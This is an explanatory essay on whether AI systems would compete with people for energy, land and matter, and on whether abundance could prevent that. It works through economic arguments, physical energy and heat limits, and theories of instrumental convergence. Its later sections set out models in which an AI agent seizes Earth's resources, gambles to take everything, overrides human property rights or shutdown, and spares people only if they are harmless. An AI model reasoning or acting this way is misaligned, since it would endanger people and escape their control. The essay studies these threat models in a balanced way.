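# Competition between humans and AI systems for scarce resources, and whether abundance can end it

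## The dispute and its terms

People and AI systems use some of the same physical resources. Data centres, which house the computers that run AI systems, take electricity from the grid that also serves homes. They occupy land that could be used for houses or crops, and they contain chips and metals that other industries would buy. Economists, philosophers and AI researchers disagree about what would happen if AI systems could do most or all of the work that people now do. Some argue that such systems must eventually compete with people for resources, and that people would lose. Others answer that these systems would make the economy so productive that everyone could have plenty, if the gains were shared.

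### The two arguments

Writers put the case for conflict in different ways, but most versions come down to four premises:

1. An AI system that pursues goals needs resources, such as energy, matter, space and computing hardware.
2. The supply of these resources is finite.
3. AI systems will come to use resources more productively than people do, and will multiply faster.
4. People lose what AI systems take.

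Therefore, as AI systems improve and multiply, people will get less and less, and in the end perhaps too little to live on.

The basic argument is more than two centuries old. Thomas Malthus, an English clergyman and economist, began his *Essay on the Principle of Population* (1798) from two assumptions: people need food, and they will go on having children. Unchecked, population multiplies, while the food supply grows only by fixed additions. If the population doubles every generation and the harvest grows each time by its original amount, after five generations there are 32 times as many people and six times as much food. Population cannot outgrow food for long, so hardship and early death limit it, and the typical person ends up at the subsistence level, the consumption a person needs to survive. The argument's first premise came later, from *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), in which the computer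 scientist Steve Omohundro argued that even a chess-playing robot would try to acquire resources unless its builders designed it very carefully. From 2017 the economist Anton Korinek combined the two ideas. His *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus* (2018) treats humans and machines as two populations that each absorb resources, supply labour, and grow or shrink according to what they absorb. "Humans consume food and machines absorb electricity," he remarks in the Darden School of Business' *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents*, "but the basic economic function is the same."

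The reasoning behind the third premise appears in Korinek and Stiglitz (2017), *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*. Humans turn food and housing into more humans about as slowly as they ever did, whereas the computing power that a dollar buys has doubled roughly every two years. The conclusion follows even if nobody attacks anybody, because AI systems bid for land and energy, prices rise, and people whose incomes do not keep up buy less. Korinek and Stiglitz expect the early stages to look different, with people gaining from cheap machine output while the machines mostly consume resources such as silicon, for which people have little direct use.

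The argument has two gaps. First, a finite resource need not be scarce. The sand in the Sahara is finite, but people do not go without it because somebody else has taken it. Second, the fourth premise equates buying with taking. A farmer who sells a field to a data-centre firm no longer has the field but does have the money, though a tenant who worked that field may have neither. Korinek and Stiglitz address part of this by limiting their scenario to the case where humans "do not or cannot assert ownership rights" over AI systems.

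The case for abundance has three premises:

1. Output can grow faster than human needs.
2. Governments or owners can reallocate the gains, so that nobody ends up worse off.
3. Trade costs less than fighting, even for the stronger side.

Therefore everyone can have abundance, meaning enough output to give every person a high material standard of living, and neither people nor AI systems have good reason to fight over resources.

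The first premise has some historical support. Output in the advanced countries has grown about 20-fold since the Industrial Revolution, according to Korinek's *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024). Korinek argues that once machines can do all human work, and the economy can make more machines, no fixed input limits output any longer. This assumes that the economy can make more of everything it needs, which a defender of the conflict argument would deny for land or energy.

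On the second premise, Korinek and Stiglitz point out that technological progress by definition expands what an economy can produce. The winners therefore gain more money than the losers lose, and could compensate them in full. But they may not do so, and Korinek and Stiglitz conclude that without redistribution, workers may end up poorer in absolute terms.

On his website, Self-Aware Systems (2009), Omohundro argues for the third premise. Rivals in a conflict would make themselves so complicated that each must use resources merely to observe and model the other, and this waste gives both a reason to prefer peace. This could protect weaker parties too, because posing a hard problem can take much less computation than solving it, so a weak party can make an attack on it require a lot of resources. The argument is a sketch that relies on an unproved (though widely believed) conjecture about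 which problems computers can solve quickly, and it is not obvious that people could use this strategy against systems that think much faster than they do.

Someone could accept all seven premises, because the abundance argument concerns what can happen and the conflict argument concerns what will happen if nobody intervenes. Many people may still have little in a world that has plenty.

### Scarcity and abundance

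A thing is scarce if it is limited enough that one use excludes another, which gives it a positive price. A parking space in a city centre is scarce. A good is rival if one person's consumption takes it away from others, as with a sandwich but not its recipe. AI systems are partly rival, since copying a trained model leaves the original intact but every copy that runs uses up electricity. A fixed resource is one whose supply nobody can expand over the period considered, such as seafront land in a small town. Economists also call it a non-reproducible or irreproducible factor. A reproducible input is one that the economy can make more of, such as delivery vans, robots or chips.

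*Labor Market Challenges in the Age of AI* (Korinek, 2024) classes computing power and robots as reproducible but still scarce, and land, energy and raw materials as irreproducible. It adds a third category, intellectual property, which is scarce only because the law makes it so. Whether energy counts as irreproducible depends on the period. A country's stock of power stations is fixed over a single winter, but it can build more over twenty years, and over a very long span physical limits constrain supply again. Quite a few disputes about whether a resource is fixed are really about which period to consider.

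Human labour has moved between these categories. In Korinek's account, land was the bottleneck before the Industrial Revolution, and the population grew until an extra worker produced only enough to survive on. Afterwards, the economy could add machines and improve technology much faster than it could add people, so labour became the bottleneck and wages rose along with output. If machines can replace any worker, the economy can expand its supply of labour too, and workers lose the advantage their scarcity gave them.

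Scarcity persists even when most goods are cheap, because anything still limited has to go to one user or another, and relative prices determine which. Suppose a household has 1,000 dollars a month and spends 700 on goods and 300 on rent. Automation then cuts the price of all goods by 90 percent, so the same purchases cost 70, but newly rich buyers want the same land and the rent rises to 1,000. The household's old way of life now costs 1,070 dollars, which is more than it has, although nearly everything has become cheaper. Whether it would be content in a smaller home filled with cheap goods depends on how much it minds losing the space. A household that owned its home would avoid this problem and could let a room at the new price.

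Korinek and Stiglitz make the same point about cities, where competition for central land can push workers to the edge of town and into longer commutes, even if their wages buy as many manufactured goods as before. When technologists predict that everything will become far cheaper, Korinek replies that only relative prices matter, and that labour, whose price is the wage, may become cheaper while energy becomes more expensive.

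### Who owns the AI systems

The word "take" in the conflict argument covers two situations that have little in common. In one, firms buy electricity, land and chips to run AI systems that people own. The systems hold no property, and whatever they earn goes to their owners. In the other, AI systems hold or seize resources for their own ends. The two situations call for different premises:

| Premise | People own the AI systems | AI systems act for their own ends |
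|---|---|---|
| Agents with goals need resources | Not needed, since customers' demand is enough | Needed, and the systems must also want a great deal |
| Resources are finite | Needed, though slow-growing supply will do | Needed for the long run |
| AI systems use resources better and multiply faster | Needed in part: running them must pay better than rival uses | Needed in full |
| People lose what AI systems take | Some people lose and others gain | People as a whole can lose |
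| Output can outgrow needs | Needed | Needed |
| Society can reallocate the gains | Needed for people without property, through tax and law | Needed if people own too little, and the AI systems must comply |
| Trade costs less than fighting | Hardly needed where courts enforce contracts | Needed |

A data centre can outbid a factory for power because its customers pay more, whether or not its software has goals. A shortage of electricity or chips today is therefore evidence of this kind of competition, but very weak evidence that an autonomous system would seize anything. Likewise, a proof that well-designed AI systems would never steal would not help a tenant whose landlord has found a better-paying use for the land.

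Korinek describes an economy in which machines receive only their upkeep, while people receive their own wages and all the income from fixed resources. This could be a world where people own everything, including the machines, or equally, he notes, one where the machines are "emancipated but broke". Resources are distributed the same way in both cases, so giving AI systems legal freedom would cost people nothing in that economy. People would lose income if the machines began to collect the returns from land and energy.

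An AI system can act independently without owning anything. In the first part of *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents*, a computer system counts as an intelligent agent if it behaves autonomously, senses its environment and other agents, can act on that environment, and has goals; it doesn't have to own anything. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, expect that agents able to carry out long, complex tasks with little direct human oversight may spread across the economy within a decade. Such an agent could still be spending its owner's money on its owner's business.

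Some cases fall in between. Ely and Szentes (2023), whose model Hadfield and Koh summarise in *An Economy of AI Agents*, treat AI as an input that can produce either goods for people or copies of itself. If some machines copy themselves too much, and nobody can reliably tell them from the well-behaved ones, prices stop allocating resources properly, even if no machine has legal rights or an army. Korinek suggests large technology companies as another in-between case, because they absorb growing amounts of resources while their shareholders have very limited control.

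Humans might also lose ownership of AI systems. Korinek and Stiglitz observe that the people who set and enforced property rights in the past were not always the most intelligent, and that humans could still threaten to switch off the computers that run AI systems. They doubt this would work if AI systems were far more capable than humans, and compare humans in that case to a two-year-old trying to enforce property rights against adults.

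### Three questions for the evidence

Whether there are enough resources depends on how much energy, land and material exists or can come into use over a given period, and on how much people need and AI systems would use. The answer bears on the second premise of the conflict argument and the first premise of the abundance argument.

When a fixed resource becomes more valuable, its owner gains and everyone who has to buy or rent it pays more. Ownership therefore decides whether growth makes a particular person richer or poorer, and it can change through taxes, inheritance or sale even if the supply of the resource stays the same.

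The stronger party might not respect that ownership. Korinek (2018), in *Artificially Intelligent Agents*, lists property rights among "human constructs". A title deed protects its owner only to the extent that others are willing, or need, to honour it. The stronger party is a company or a government if people own the AI systems, but it may be the systems themselves if they act for their own ends.

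A favourable answer to one of these questions does not imply a favourable answer to the others. Ample sunlight does not feed somebody who has no claim on any of it, and shares in an AI company are worthless if the company can safely stop paying the holder. Conversely, if energy and land ran short, the people who owned them would grow rich, provided their ownership held.

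## How much energy and matter there is, and how much people need

Energy is the easiest resource to add up, because physicists have measured the supply and statisticians record most of the use. The supply of many materials also depends on energy, since a society with plenty of it can dig deeper, recycle more and bring materials from farther away.

### An energy budget

A square metre facing the Sun just above Earth's atmosphere receives 1,360 watts, according to the physicist Tom Murphy's *Limits to economic growth* (2022). The same power passes through every square metre of a sphere around the Sun with a radius of 150 million kilometres, so the Sun's total output is about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts. Earth intercepts a disc of that light about 6,400 kilometres in radius, which carries roughly 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts.

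Human use is tiny beside this. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, put the world's energy consumption in 2022 at 180,000 terawatt-hours, an average of 2 × 10¹³ watts, or about 2.5 kilowatts per person. An average American uses roughly 10 kilowatts, so eight billion people living at that level would use 8 × 10¹³ watts. Bare biological need is much lower. A human body runs on about 100 watts, and Eliezer Yudkowsky works out in MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* that 800 gigawatts would keep everyone's body going. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he co-founded.)

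| Flow of energy | Watts | Multiple of present human use |
|---|---|---|
| Human bodies, at 100 watts each | 8 × 10¹¹ | 0.04 |
| Present human use | 2 × 10¹³ | 1 |
| Everyone at the US level | 8 × 10¹³ | 4 |
| Sunlight that Earth intercepts | 1.7 × 10¹⁷ | 8,500 |
| The Sun's whole output | 3.8 × 10²⁶ | 19 trillion |

Korinek and Stiglitz say in a footnote that humans consume about 0.1 percent of the energy that Earth receives from the Sun. The figures above give 0.012 percent, so they understate the room for growth by a factor of eight or nine. The correction supports their point that AI might lift one resource constraint after another, but only slightly, because an economy whose energy use grew by 30 percent a year would use up the extra room in about eight years.

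Energy statistics also leave out people's largest use of sunlight, which is growing food. Farms and pasture cover roughly a tenth of Earth's surface, so they receive about a tenth of its sunlight, several hundred times as much power as people get from all their fuel and electricity. Crops turn very little of that sunlight into food. Yudkowsky's 800 gigawatts might be enough if people could make food from electricity efficiently, but present farming needs a great deal of sunlit land.

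### How long growth could last

If energy use grows at a constant annual rate *g*, it reaches a limit after ln(limit ÷ present use) ÷ ln(1 + *g*) years. Murphy uses a rate of 2.3 percent, which is close to the past century's growth rate and convenient because it multiplies use by ten every hundred years. After about 400 years at that rate, people would use as much energy as Earth intercepts from the Sun, and after about 1,300 years they would use the Sun's entire output. They would need the output of all 100 billion stars in the Milky Way 1,100 years after that, although light takes 100,000 years to cross the galaxy.

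Suppose instead that automation raised the growth of energy use to 30 percent a year, about three times the pace of China's economy in its fastest decades. The 400 years would shrink to 35, and the 1,300 to less than 120. Extra supply adds little time, because the time to reach the limit depends on the limit's logarithm. Doubling the supply postpones the limit by 30 years at 2.3 percent growth, and by less than three years at 30 percent.

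People would run out of farmland long before the 400 years were over. On his blog, Do the Math, Murphy calculates that after about 275 years, solar panels with 20 percent efficiency would cover all the land, leaving nowhere to grow food. Perfectly efficient panels would allow another 70 years of growth, and covering the oceans with them another 55. Murphy isn't predicting this. He uses the extrapolation to show that such growth in energy use must stop at some point, and he notes that it has already slowed over the past 50 years. Machines that build more machines could speed it up again, which would bring the limit closer.

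### Waste heat

Heat becomes a problem before sunlight runs out. Nearly all the energy that people use ends up as heat, and Earth can lose heat only by radiating it into space, which it does faster as it warms. Balbi and Lingam assume that absorbed sunlight plus waste heat must equal outgoing radiation, which rises with the fourth power of temperature. If a planet has a surface temperature T₀ and reflects a fraction A of the incoming sunlight S, then waste heat of Q watts per square metre warms it by:

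ΔT = T₀ × [(1 + 4Q ÷ ((1 − A)S))^(1/4) − 1]

For Earth, T₀ is 288 kelvin and A is about 0.3. Q is currently about 0.04 watts per square metre, compared with 2.7 from the greenhouse gases people have added. If everyone used as much energy as Americans do, Q would rise to 0.16 and the direct warming would be about a twentieth of a degree. Waste heat is therefore no obstacle to a high standard of living for eight billion people, though greenhouse gases could be if the energy came from fossil fuels.

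Balbi and Lingam consider two warming thresholds. Rapid warming of 6 degrees might cause biodiversity to collapse worldwide, and warming of about 42 degrees could start to strip the planet of its liquid water. By their formula, reaching the first threshold would take about 500 times present energy use, and reaching the second about 4,300 times. Energy use would reach those levels in roughly 270 and 370 years if it grew 2.3 percent a year, and in 24 and 32 years if it grew 30 percent a year. The model is crude. It gave 0.36 degrees of warming for the United States and western Europe in 2100, where climate simulations gave 0.44 to 0.54. But errors of this size hardly matter here, since even a tenfold error in the heat would move the dates by only a century at 2.3 percent growth, or nine years at 30 percent.

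How much energy use warms the planet depends partly on the source. Earth would have absorbed most of the sunlight that falls on a solar panel anyway, so panels add heat only to the extent that they reflect less light than whatever they cover. In the ideal case, the extra heat is 30 percent of the power they collect. By contrast, all the energy that fusion reactors release or satellites send down to the ground becomes extra heat, as Pueyo (2018) also observes in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*. An AI system in orbit could radiate its heat directly into space, so the limit applies only to industry on Earth. Chips need cooling but not a biosphere, so whoever ran them might still gain from adding heat after the planet had become dangerous for people.

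### Energy use and economic value

A cap on energy would not automatically cap the economy, because economists measure output by its value, not by the energy used to produce it. Murphy estimates that the world economy grows by about 3 percent a year, with 2 points coming from using more energy and 1 from getting more value out of each unit. He argues that this second source of growth will also run out. Electric motors are already 80 to 90 percent efficient, and LED lights are within a factor of three of the theoretical maximum. Do the Math's *Can Economic Growth Last?* (2011) puts the remaining efficiency gain for the whole economy at about a factor of two, mainly because two-thirds of American energy passes through heat engines, such as car engines and power-station turbines, which thermodynamics leaves little room to improve.

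Further growth would then have to come from activities that use hardly any physical resources, such as counselling or trading fine art. If half the economy were physical when energy use levelled off, and total output kept growing tenfold per century, physical goods would make up 5 percent of the economy after 100 years and 0.5 percent after 200. Murphy thinks this is absurd, because food and energy would be almost free, and one person could afford to buy the entire supply and then raise the price. He concludes that economic growth must stop fairly soon after physical growth does.

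The economist Noah Smith rejects this step on his blog, Noahpinion. Air is essential, finite and free, but nobody corners the market in it, because buying it up would raise the price. Smith agrees that energy use can't grow forever, but points out that economists use "long-term" growth to mean a trend over a few decades, so a limit 400 years away doesn't undermine their models.

Both replies are weaker if AI systems are in the market. Air is free because nobody has much use for more of it than they breathe, but an AI operator can turn almost any spare kilowatt-hour into more computing. Energy could therefore stay expensive even after every person had as much as they wanted. Faster growth would also bring the limit closer, from 400 years away at 2.3 percent a year to only 35 years away at 30 percent.

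Holden Karnofsky's *This Can't Go On* derives a limit on economic growth from the number of atoms in the galaxy rather than from energy. If the economy grew by 2 percent a year for 8,200 years, it would be 3 × 10⁷⁰ times its present size. The galaxy probably has fewer than 10⁷⁰ atoms, so each atom would have to support several economies as large as today's. An economy that doubled every year would hit the same limit within about 250 years. In *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"*, Karnofsky reports some readers' objection that creativity could keep improving life without using more material. Counting atoms can't strictly refute this objection, since a dollar of output is not a quantity of matter. The dispute hardly matters for the question of abundance, though, because a high material standard of living for everyone takes perhaps four times present energy use, far below any of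 these limits.

### Materials on Earth and in space

The astronomer Martin Elvis and the philosopher Tony Milligan make a similar calculation for iron in *How much of the Solar System should we leave as Wilderness?* (2019). They estimate that the asteroid belt contains about a billion billion tonnes of it, compared with 82 billion tonnes in Earth's reserves. Even an eighth of the belt's iron would be more than a million times those reserves. The comparison overstates the usable supply in asteroids, because reserves include only ore that firms could extract at a profit, and nobody can yet mine an asteroid at a profit. Exploration would also be slow. At the current rate of about 15 planetary missions a decade, space agencies would need 130 years to visit each of the solar system's nearly 200 round bodies once.

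Exponential growth would use up this stock too. At 3.5 percent a year, the use of iron doubles every 20 years and grows a millionfold in 20 doublings, so a space economy would reach an eighth of the belt's iron in about 400 years. It would exhaust the rest in three more doublings, or 60 years. The Kuiper Belt, beyond Neptune, may hold ten times as much material, but this would last only another 60 years or so. At 30 percent growth, reaching an eighth of the asteroid belt's iron would take 53 years, and exhausting the rest would take eight more.

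People can melt down iron and use it again, unlike energy. Pueyo argues that sufficiently advanced technology would reduce all material limits to a single energy limit, because with enough energy people could recover even minerals scattered through the environment. That may be true eventually, but Murphy warns that people can't count on known reserves of copper, cobalt and lithium to last for centuries. More energy also wouldn't increase Earth's surface area.

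### What it would cost to spare Earth

A civilisation that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors could capture its whole output. If Earth has radius R and lies at distance d from the Sun, it intercepts an area of πR² out of a sphere of area 4πd², which is a fraction of R² ÷ 4d², or 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰. Leaving Earth its sunlight would reduce the civilisation's energy by about one part in two billion. An economy growing by 30 percent a year would make up that loss in about a twentieth of a second. MIRI compares asking for this sunlight to asking a man with $170 billion for $77. Yudkowsky argues that the man will probably refuse, and whether an AI system would leave Earth its sunlight depends on its goals.

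Sparing only one part in two billion of the Sun's light would require the collectors to move out of the way as Earth passed. A permanent gap along Earth's whole orbit would give up about one part in 23,000. The collectors would also have to get rid of their own heat. If they circled the Sun inside Earth's orbit and radiated evenly in all directions, Earth would receive as much power from them in infrared as it now receives in sunlight. Together with the spared sunlight, this would warm Earth by more than 50 degrees, according to Balbi and Lingam's formula, so the civilisation would have to direct its heat away from Earth as well as leave a gap.

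A more serious problem is that the fraction describes the end of the process. Early on, Earth is the only source of energy and materials anyone can reach. An economy confined to Earth would give up the whole supply if it left the planet all its sunlight, and about a tenth if it spared only the farms and pasture. The first collectors, and the factories that make them, would have to use Earth's metals, land and power stations, and a builder who took these without regard for people might finish sooner.

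If the economy is growing by 30 percent a year, a one-year delay in finishing leaves it 23 percent smaller at any given date than it would have been. That loss is half a billion times as large as the loss from leaving Earth its sunlight. But the Sun will shine for roughly another five billion years, so a civilisation that had no rivals and valued all those years equally would lose only one part in five billion by waiting a year, which is less than it would lose by leaving Earth its sunlight. A civilisation racing a rival for the same resources might lose nearly everything by waiting. The loss from waiting therefore depends much more on competition than on the amount of sunlight.

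The philosopher Nick Bostrom has suggested that even a tiny share of an astronomically large economy would be a fortune. Pueyo replies that most of the growth might be in virtual goods, while environmental limits and competing users might make food more expensive, as newly rich buyers pushed up the rent in the earlier household example. Physical estimates can't settle this disagreement, because it is about prices and incomes rather than total supply. They are also of little use for predicting next year's supply, because nobody can use sunlight until somebody builds the equipment to collect it.

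## Theories of how much an AI would want

Whether an AI system would give up even the tiny share of the Sun's energy that reaches Earth depends on what it wants and how much of it. Nobody can observe the preferences of AI systems far more capable than today's, so theorists assume an agent with some goal and work out which actions would serve it.

### Why an AI system might want resources

In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) develops his example of a robot whose only goal is to win as many chess games as possible against good players. More computing power would improve its play, and money would pay for chess books and tutors, so it has reason to acquire both. Its utility function, which scores each possible outcome, counts only chess victories. Robbing a bank is therefore bad for the robot only if it would lead to less chess, for instance because the police would confiscate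 its computers. The robot would also prefer to acquire resources early, so that it could use them for longer and keep rivals from getting them first.

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) defines "drives" as tendencies that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. He also has to explain why a machine would pursue any goal single-mindedly. In *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) argues that inconsistent preferences waste resources. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could spend time and energy travelling in circles for ever. A system that could improve itself would remove such flaws until it behaved as if it maximised expected utility, which is the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. But a consistent agent isn't necessarily greedy, since it could want one cup of tea a day and nothing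 else.

Bostrom turned the argument into a general thesis, instrumental convergence, under which agents with very different goals would seek the same means, including resources. These means raise the chance of success for many goals in many situations, so he inferred that many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He combined this with the orthogonality thesis, the idea that almost any level of intelligence is compatible with almost any goal. If both are true, a very intelligent machine need not share human values, and could want more resources even if its goal sounded harmless. Bostrom allowed for exceptions. An agent with no easy way to expand might not find expansion worthwhile, and one that started late might find that its rivals had already taken everything.

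### A model of an agent that takes resources

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) restates the argument as a mathematical model. The model divides the universe into regions, each with its own state. At every step the agent chooses one action for each region, and that action determines the region's next state. The agent also divides a stock of resources among the regions, and the actions available in a region depend on the resources it puts there. Actions can use up resources, return them or produce new ones. Resources include technology as well as energy and matter, so the agent might be unable to do anything in a distant region until it has built a spacecraft.

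Eventually the agent stops, and the final states of the regions determine how well it has done:

U = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

The agent picks the sequence of actions that leads to the highest possible U. It is indifferent to a region if that region's term in U is the same whatever happens there. People might live in such a region, so it matters whether the agent would leave it alone.

The answer depends on whether the region contains what Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a "cheap lunch", a series of actions that eventually returns the resources it uses and yields some new ones. Building solar panels is an example, because the panels later generate more energy than it took to build them. If the agent has enough resources to carry out a cheap lunch without disturbing its plans elsewhere, at least one of its best plans includes taking resources from the region, although leaving them may be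 equally good. If the extra resources would also let it achieve more elsewhere than it otherwise could, every best plan includes taking some. This remains true when the agent cares a little about the region, as long as the gain elsewhere exceeds the largest difference that any change in the region could make to its utility.

A toy example, the Bit Universe, shows how an agent could destroy everything in a region where people live because it is indifferent to that region. Each region is a row of bits, and the agent wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. It can permanently destroy a bit to gain a unit of energy, or spend a unit of energy to turn a 0 into a 1. Suppose the agent cares about a region of four 0s and is indifferent to another region of four bits, where people live. Using only its own region, it would have to destroy two bits to flip the other two, leaving it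 with two 1s. If it destroys all four of the people's bits instead, it can flip all four of its own. A bonus for leaving the people's region untouched would guarantee their safety only if it were worth more to the agent than the two extra 1s.

The general theorems are weaker than this example, since they show only that the agent takes something from the region, not that it takes everything. Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue that stripping Earth of its resources would be well worth it for the agent. Each square metre of land receives about 10 million joules of sunlight a day, and the plants and other living matter on it hold another 100 million on average. Space has far more energy, but that wouldn't protect people, because the agent could take both. Anyone who expects it to leave Earth alone has to show that taking Earth's resources would use up more than the agent gained. Benson-Tilsen and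 Soares apply the same reasoning to trade, and conclude that the agent would trade with people for as long as this brought in more than force would.

These conclusions depend heavily on the model's assumptions about what an agent loses by collecting resources. Only the final state counts, so the time spent collecting them doesn't matter. A "cheap lunch" by definition leaves the agent with no net loss of resources. No other agent makes its own plans, so resistance matters only if the agent can predict its effects. The model also assumes that the agent can work out the best possible plan, which Benson-Tilsen and Soares admit no real system could do.

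The result that every best plan takes resources from the region also requires that more resources would help the agent. An agent that could already reach its best possible outcome with what it had could take the region but would have no reason to. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad discusses this model and similar theorems about agents trained by reward, and argues that none of them gives much support to fears of catastrophe.

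### Whether most goals favour taking resources

Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* challenges Bostrom's inference that an agent will pursue whatever would be useful to it, because something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. For example, being a billionaire would help most people achieve their goals, but few try to become one, since the attempt would take years and probably fail.

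Gallow models an agent with unknown goals as having random desires. Each possible world gets a score independently of the others, and all worlds have the same average score. An agent making a single choice between any two options is then equally likely to prefer either. For example, it is as likely to prefer pausing its calculation of the digits of π to turn people into building materials as it is to prefer continuing the calculation. If there are *n* options, the probability that the agent chooses any particular one is at least 1 ÷ 2ⁿ⁻¹, or 25 percent for three options.

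An agent with random desires leans towards options that leave less to chance, towards keeping its present desires, and towards choices that allow it more choices later. For example, suppose it sees ten prizes, one a day, and can take only one. It takes the first prize only if it likes that one best, which has a 10 percent probability, and otherwise waits. But keeping one's options open isn't the same as acquiring resources, or even staying alive. Gallow imagines an agent that can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, which leads to the same choice again if it survives. An agent with random desires tends to favour the roulette because it offers more choices.

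Gallow's critics reply that control over the future would be valuable for the vast majority of random goals, so most agents would gather resources early and use them later. Gallow answers that he is not at all confident which choices would best serve random desires in a long series of decisions like this.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds more truth in Bostrom's thesis. He measures an agent's power by which outcomes it could bring about and with what probabilities. If one option lets an agent do everything another does and more, a random agent is more likely than not to choose it, because the extra possibility helps with some goals and hurts with none. If an option expands the agent's possibilities in every direction, every agent that prefers some outcomes to others will choose it, and will even accept a small risk to get it. General-purpose resources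 such as money, energy and computing power could have this effect, though Tarsney cautions that treating them this way takes quite a bit of idealisation.

Gallow's even odds and Tarsney's near certainty are compatible because they apply to different choices. Gallow allows the agent to care about how it reaches an outcome, so a future in which it interrupted its calculations to gather steel gets its own random score. In Tarsney's cases, more power gives the agent new options without removing any. Tarsney acknowledges that most real choices involve trade-offs, and he proves that no convergent goal can rank every pair of options. He thinks the thesis predicts behaviour better if an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. That makes sense, because an agent with that much power would give up very few of its other options.

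Neither analysis reveals much about the goals that AI systems will have. Gallow mentions, but sets aside, the objection that random desires may be a poor guide to these goals because developers train systems for particular tasks. A system that only wants to deliver a carton of milk as soon as possible would waste time by accumulating resources, whereas a system that wants to increase a company's profits over several decades could use almost unlimited amounts. Instrumental convergence is therefore more plausible for open-ended, long-term goals than for goals in general. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, adds that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it means to promote a goal, and asks whether existing philosophical accounts would suffice.

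### How preferences affect the decision to gamble

An agent that wants more resources might still not want them enough to fight for them. Suppose an AI system can keep half of all resources for certain, or can try to take everything, with a 60 percent chance of success and nothing if it fails. If it values resources linearly, so that twice as much is twice as good, the safe half is worth 0.5 and the gamble is worth 0.6, so it gambles. If the value it places on resources is the square root of its share, the safe half is worth √0.5, or about 0.71, and the gamble is still worth 0.6, so it shares. But it would gamble if its chance of success rose to 80 percent, because the gamble would then be worth 0.8.

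In general, an agent that values a share *x* of all resources at *x*ᵃ will gamble if its chance of success exceeds *s*ᵃ, where *s* is its safe share. A smaller exponent *a* means that extra resources matter less to an agent that already has plenty. The table shows how high the chance of success must be before the agent gambles:

| How the agent values a share x | If its safe share is half | If its safe share is 1 percent |
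|---|---|---|
| x | 50% | 1% |
| √x | 71% | 10% |
| x to the power 0.1 | 93% | 63% |
| Fully satisfied by 1 percent | Never gambles | Never gambles |

The agent in the last row has satiable preferences, which a limited amount of resources can fulfil. It is the only agent in the table that would never risk what it has to get more. For the others, the decision depends on the offer as well as their preferences. The square-root agent is fairly cautious if it can keep half, but would gamble at odds of one in nine if it could keep only 1 percent. An agent with no safe share has nothing to lose, so it would gamble at very long odds even if its preferences were satiable. This is an argument for leaving AI systems some resources of their own, if they have goals that resources would serve.

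Satiation weakens an agent's motive to take more resources but doesn't remove it, partly because others might take the share it already has. Suppose an agent needs only 1 percent of all resources but thinks there is a 10 percent chance that people will take its share away. It would then try to seize everything if its chance of success were above 90 percent, even if it had no use for most of what it seized.

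Bostrom describes another way for a modest goal to generate unlimited demand. An agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips could use extra resources to check repeatedly that it has made 32. Each check is worth less than the one before, but the agent has a reason to continue as long as checking doesn't use up anything it values. This suggests that an agent with a modest goal needs a reason to stop, such as a dislike of using resources or of interfering with other people's.

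In the 1950s the economist Herbert Simon proposed agents that "satisfice", meaning they accept any plan that is good enough instead of searching for the best one. Benson-Tilsen and Soares doubt that this would be safe, because one good-enough plan is to build a powerful second agent that pursues the goal without restraint. Unlike satiation, satisficing limits only how hard an agent searches, not how much it takes.

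Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, observe that developers could build minds with preferences that are very easy to satisfy, such as a wish that at least fourteen stars exist. A mind with only that wish would have no reason to take anything from anyone, but also no reason to work. A useful system would need to want something it didn't yet have. The safest useful system might want only a modest reward for its work and care little about anything beyond that. Even if most systems were like this, a single insatiable one could be dangerous if it was strong enough to win a competition for resources.

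### Whether an AI system would spare Earth

Yudkowsky argues that an AI system wouldn't have a reason to spare Earth's sunlight just because it would give up little by doing so. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, draws the opposite conclusion from the same arithmetic. He argues that an AI system with even slight concern for people would give up the few resources needed for their survival.

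The model by Benson-Tilsen and Soares is compatible with both views. If an agent values energy linearly and the Sun's whole output is worth 1, the sunlight that reaches Earth is worth 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰. An agent with no concern for people takes that sunlight. But if it values people's survival at one millionth of the Sun's output, sparing them is worth about 2,000 times as much to it as the sunlight. The disagreement between Yudkowsky and Christiano therefore depends on whether an AI system would care about people at all, not on whether it would care much.

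What the agent cares about also matters. In the Bit Universe, an agent that gives some weight to the people's region still turns as many of that region's bits as it can into 1s and burns whatever is left over. People would be safe only if the agent gave weight to what they want. Benson-Tilsen and Soares consider this unlikely by accident, because human preferences are complicated and an agent's goals need not have anything to do with them. However, developers train language models on huge amounts of human writing, and then on people's judgements of the models' answers. This training might leave a model with some concern for human wishes even if its main goals went wrong, but nobody has shown how much concern would remain or what form it would take.

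Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare AI systems to states. A state that seeks power doesn't necessarily obliterate all its competitors, because it may place at least a modest value on the welfare of people in other countries. The comparison supports Christiano's claim that power-seeking can coexist with some concern for others. But a state also has to worry about retaliation, unlike an AI system that had already won.

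Christiano's argument is weaker if people threaten the AI system. Suppose letting them live would raise its chance of losing control by one percentage point. By sparing them, the agent would then give up an expected 1 percent of everything, which is 10,000 times what their survival is worth to it in the example and about 22 million times the value of the sunlight. It would therefore spare people only if they were harmless.

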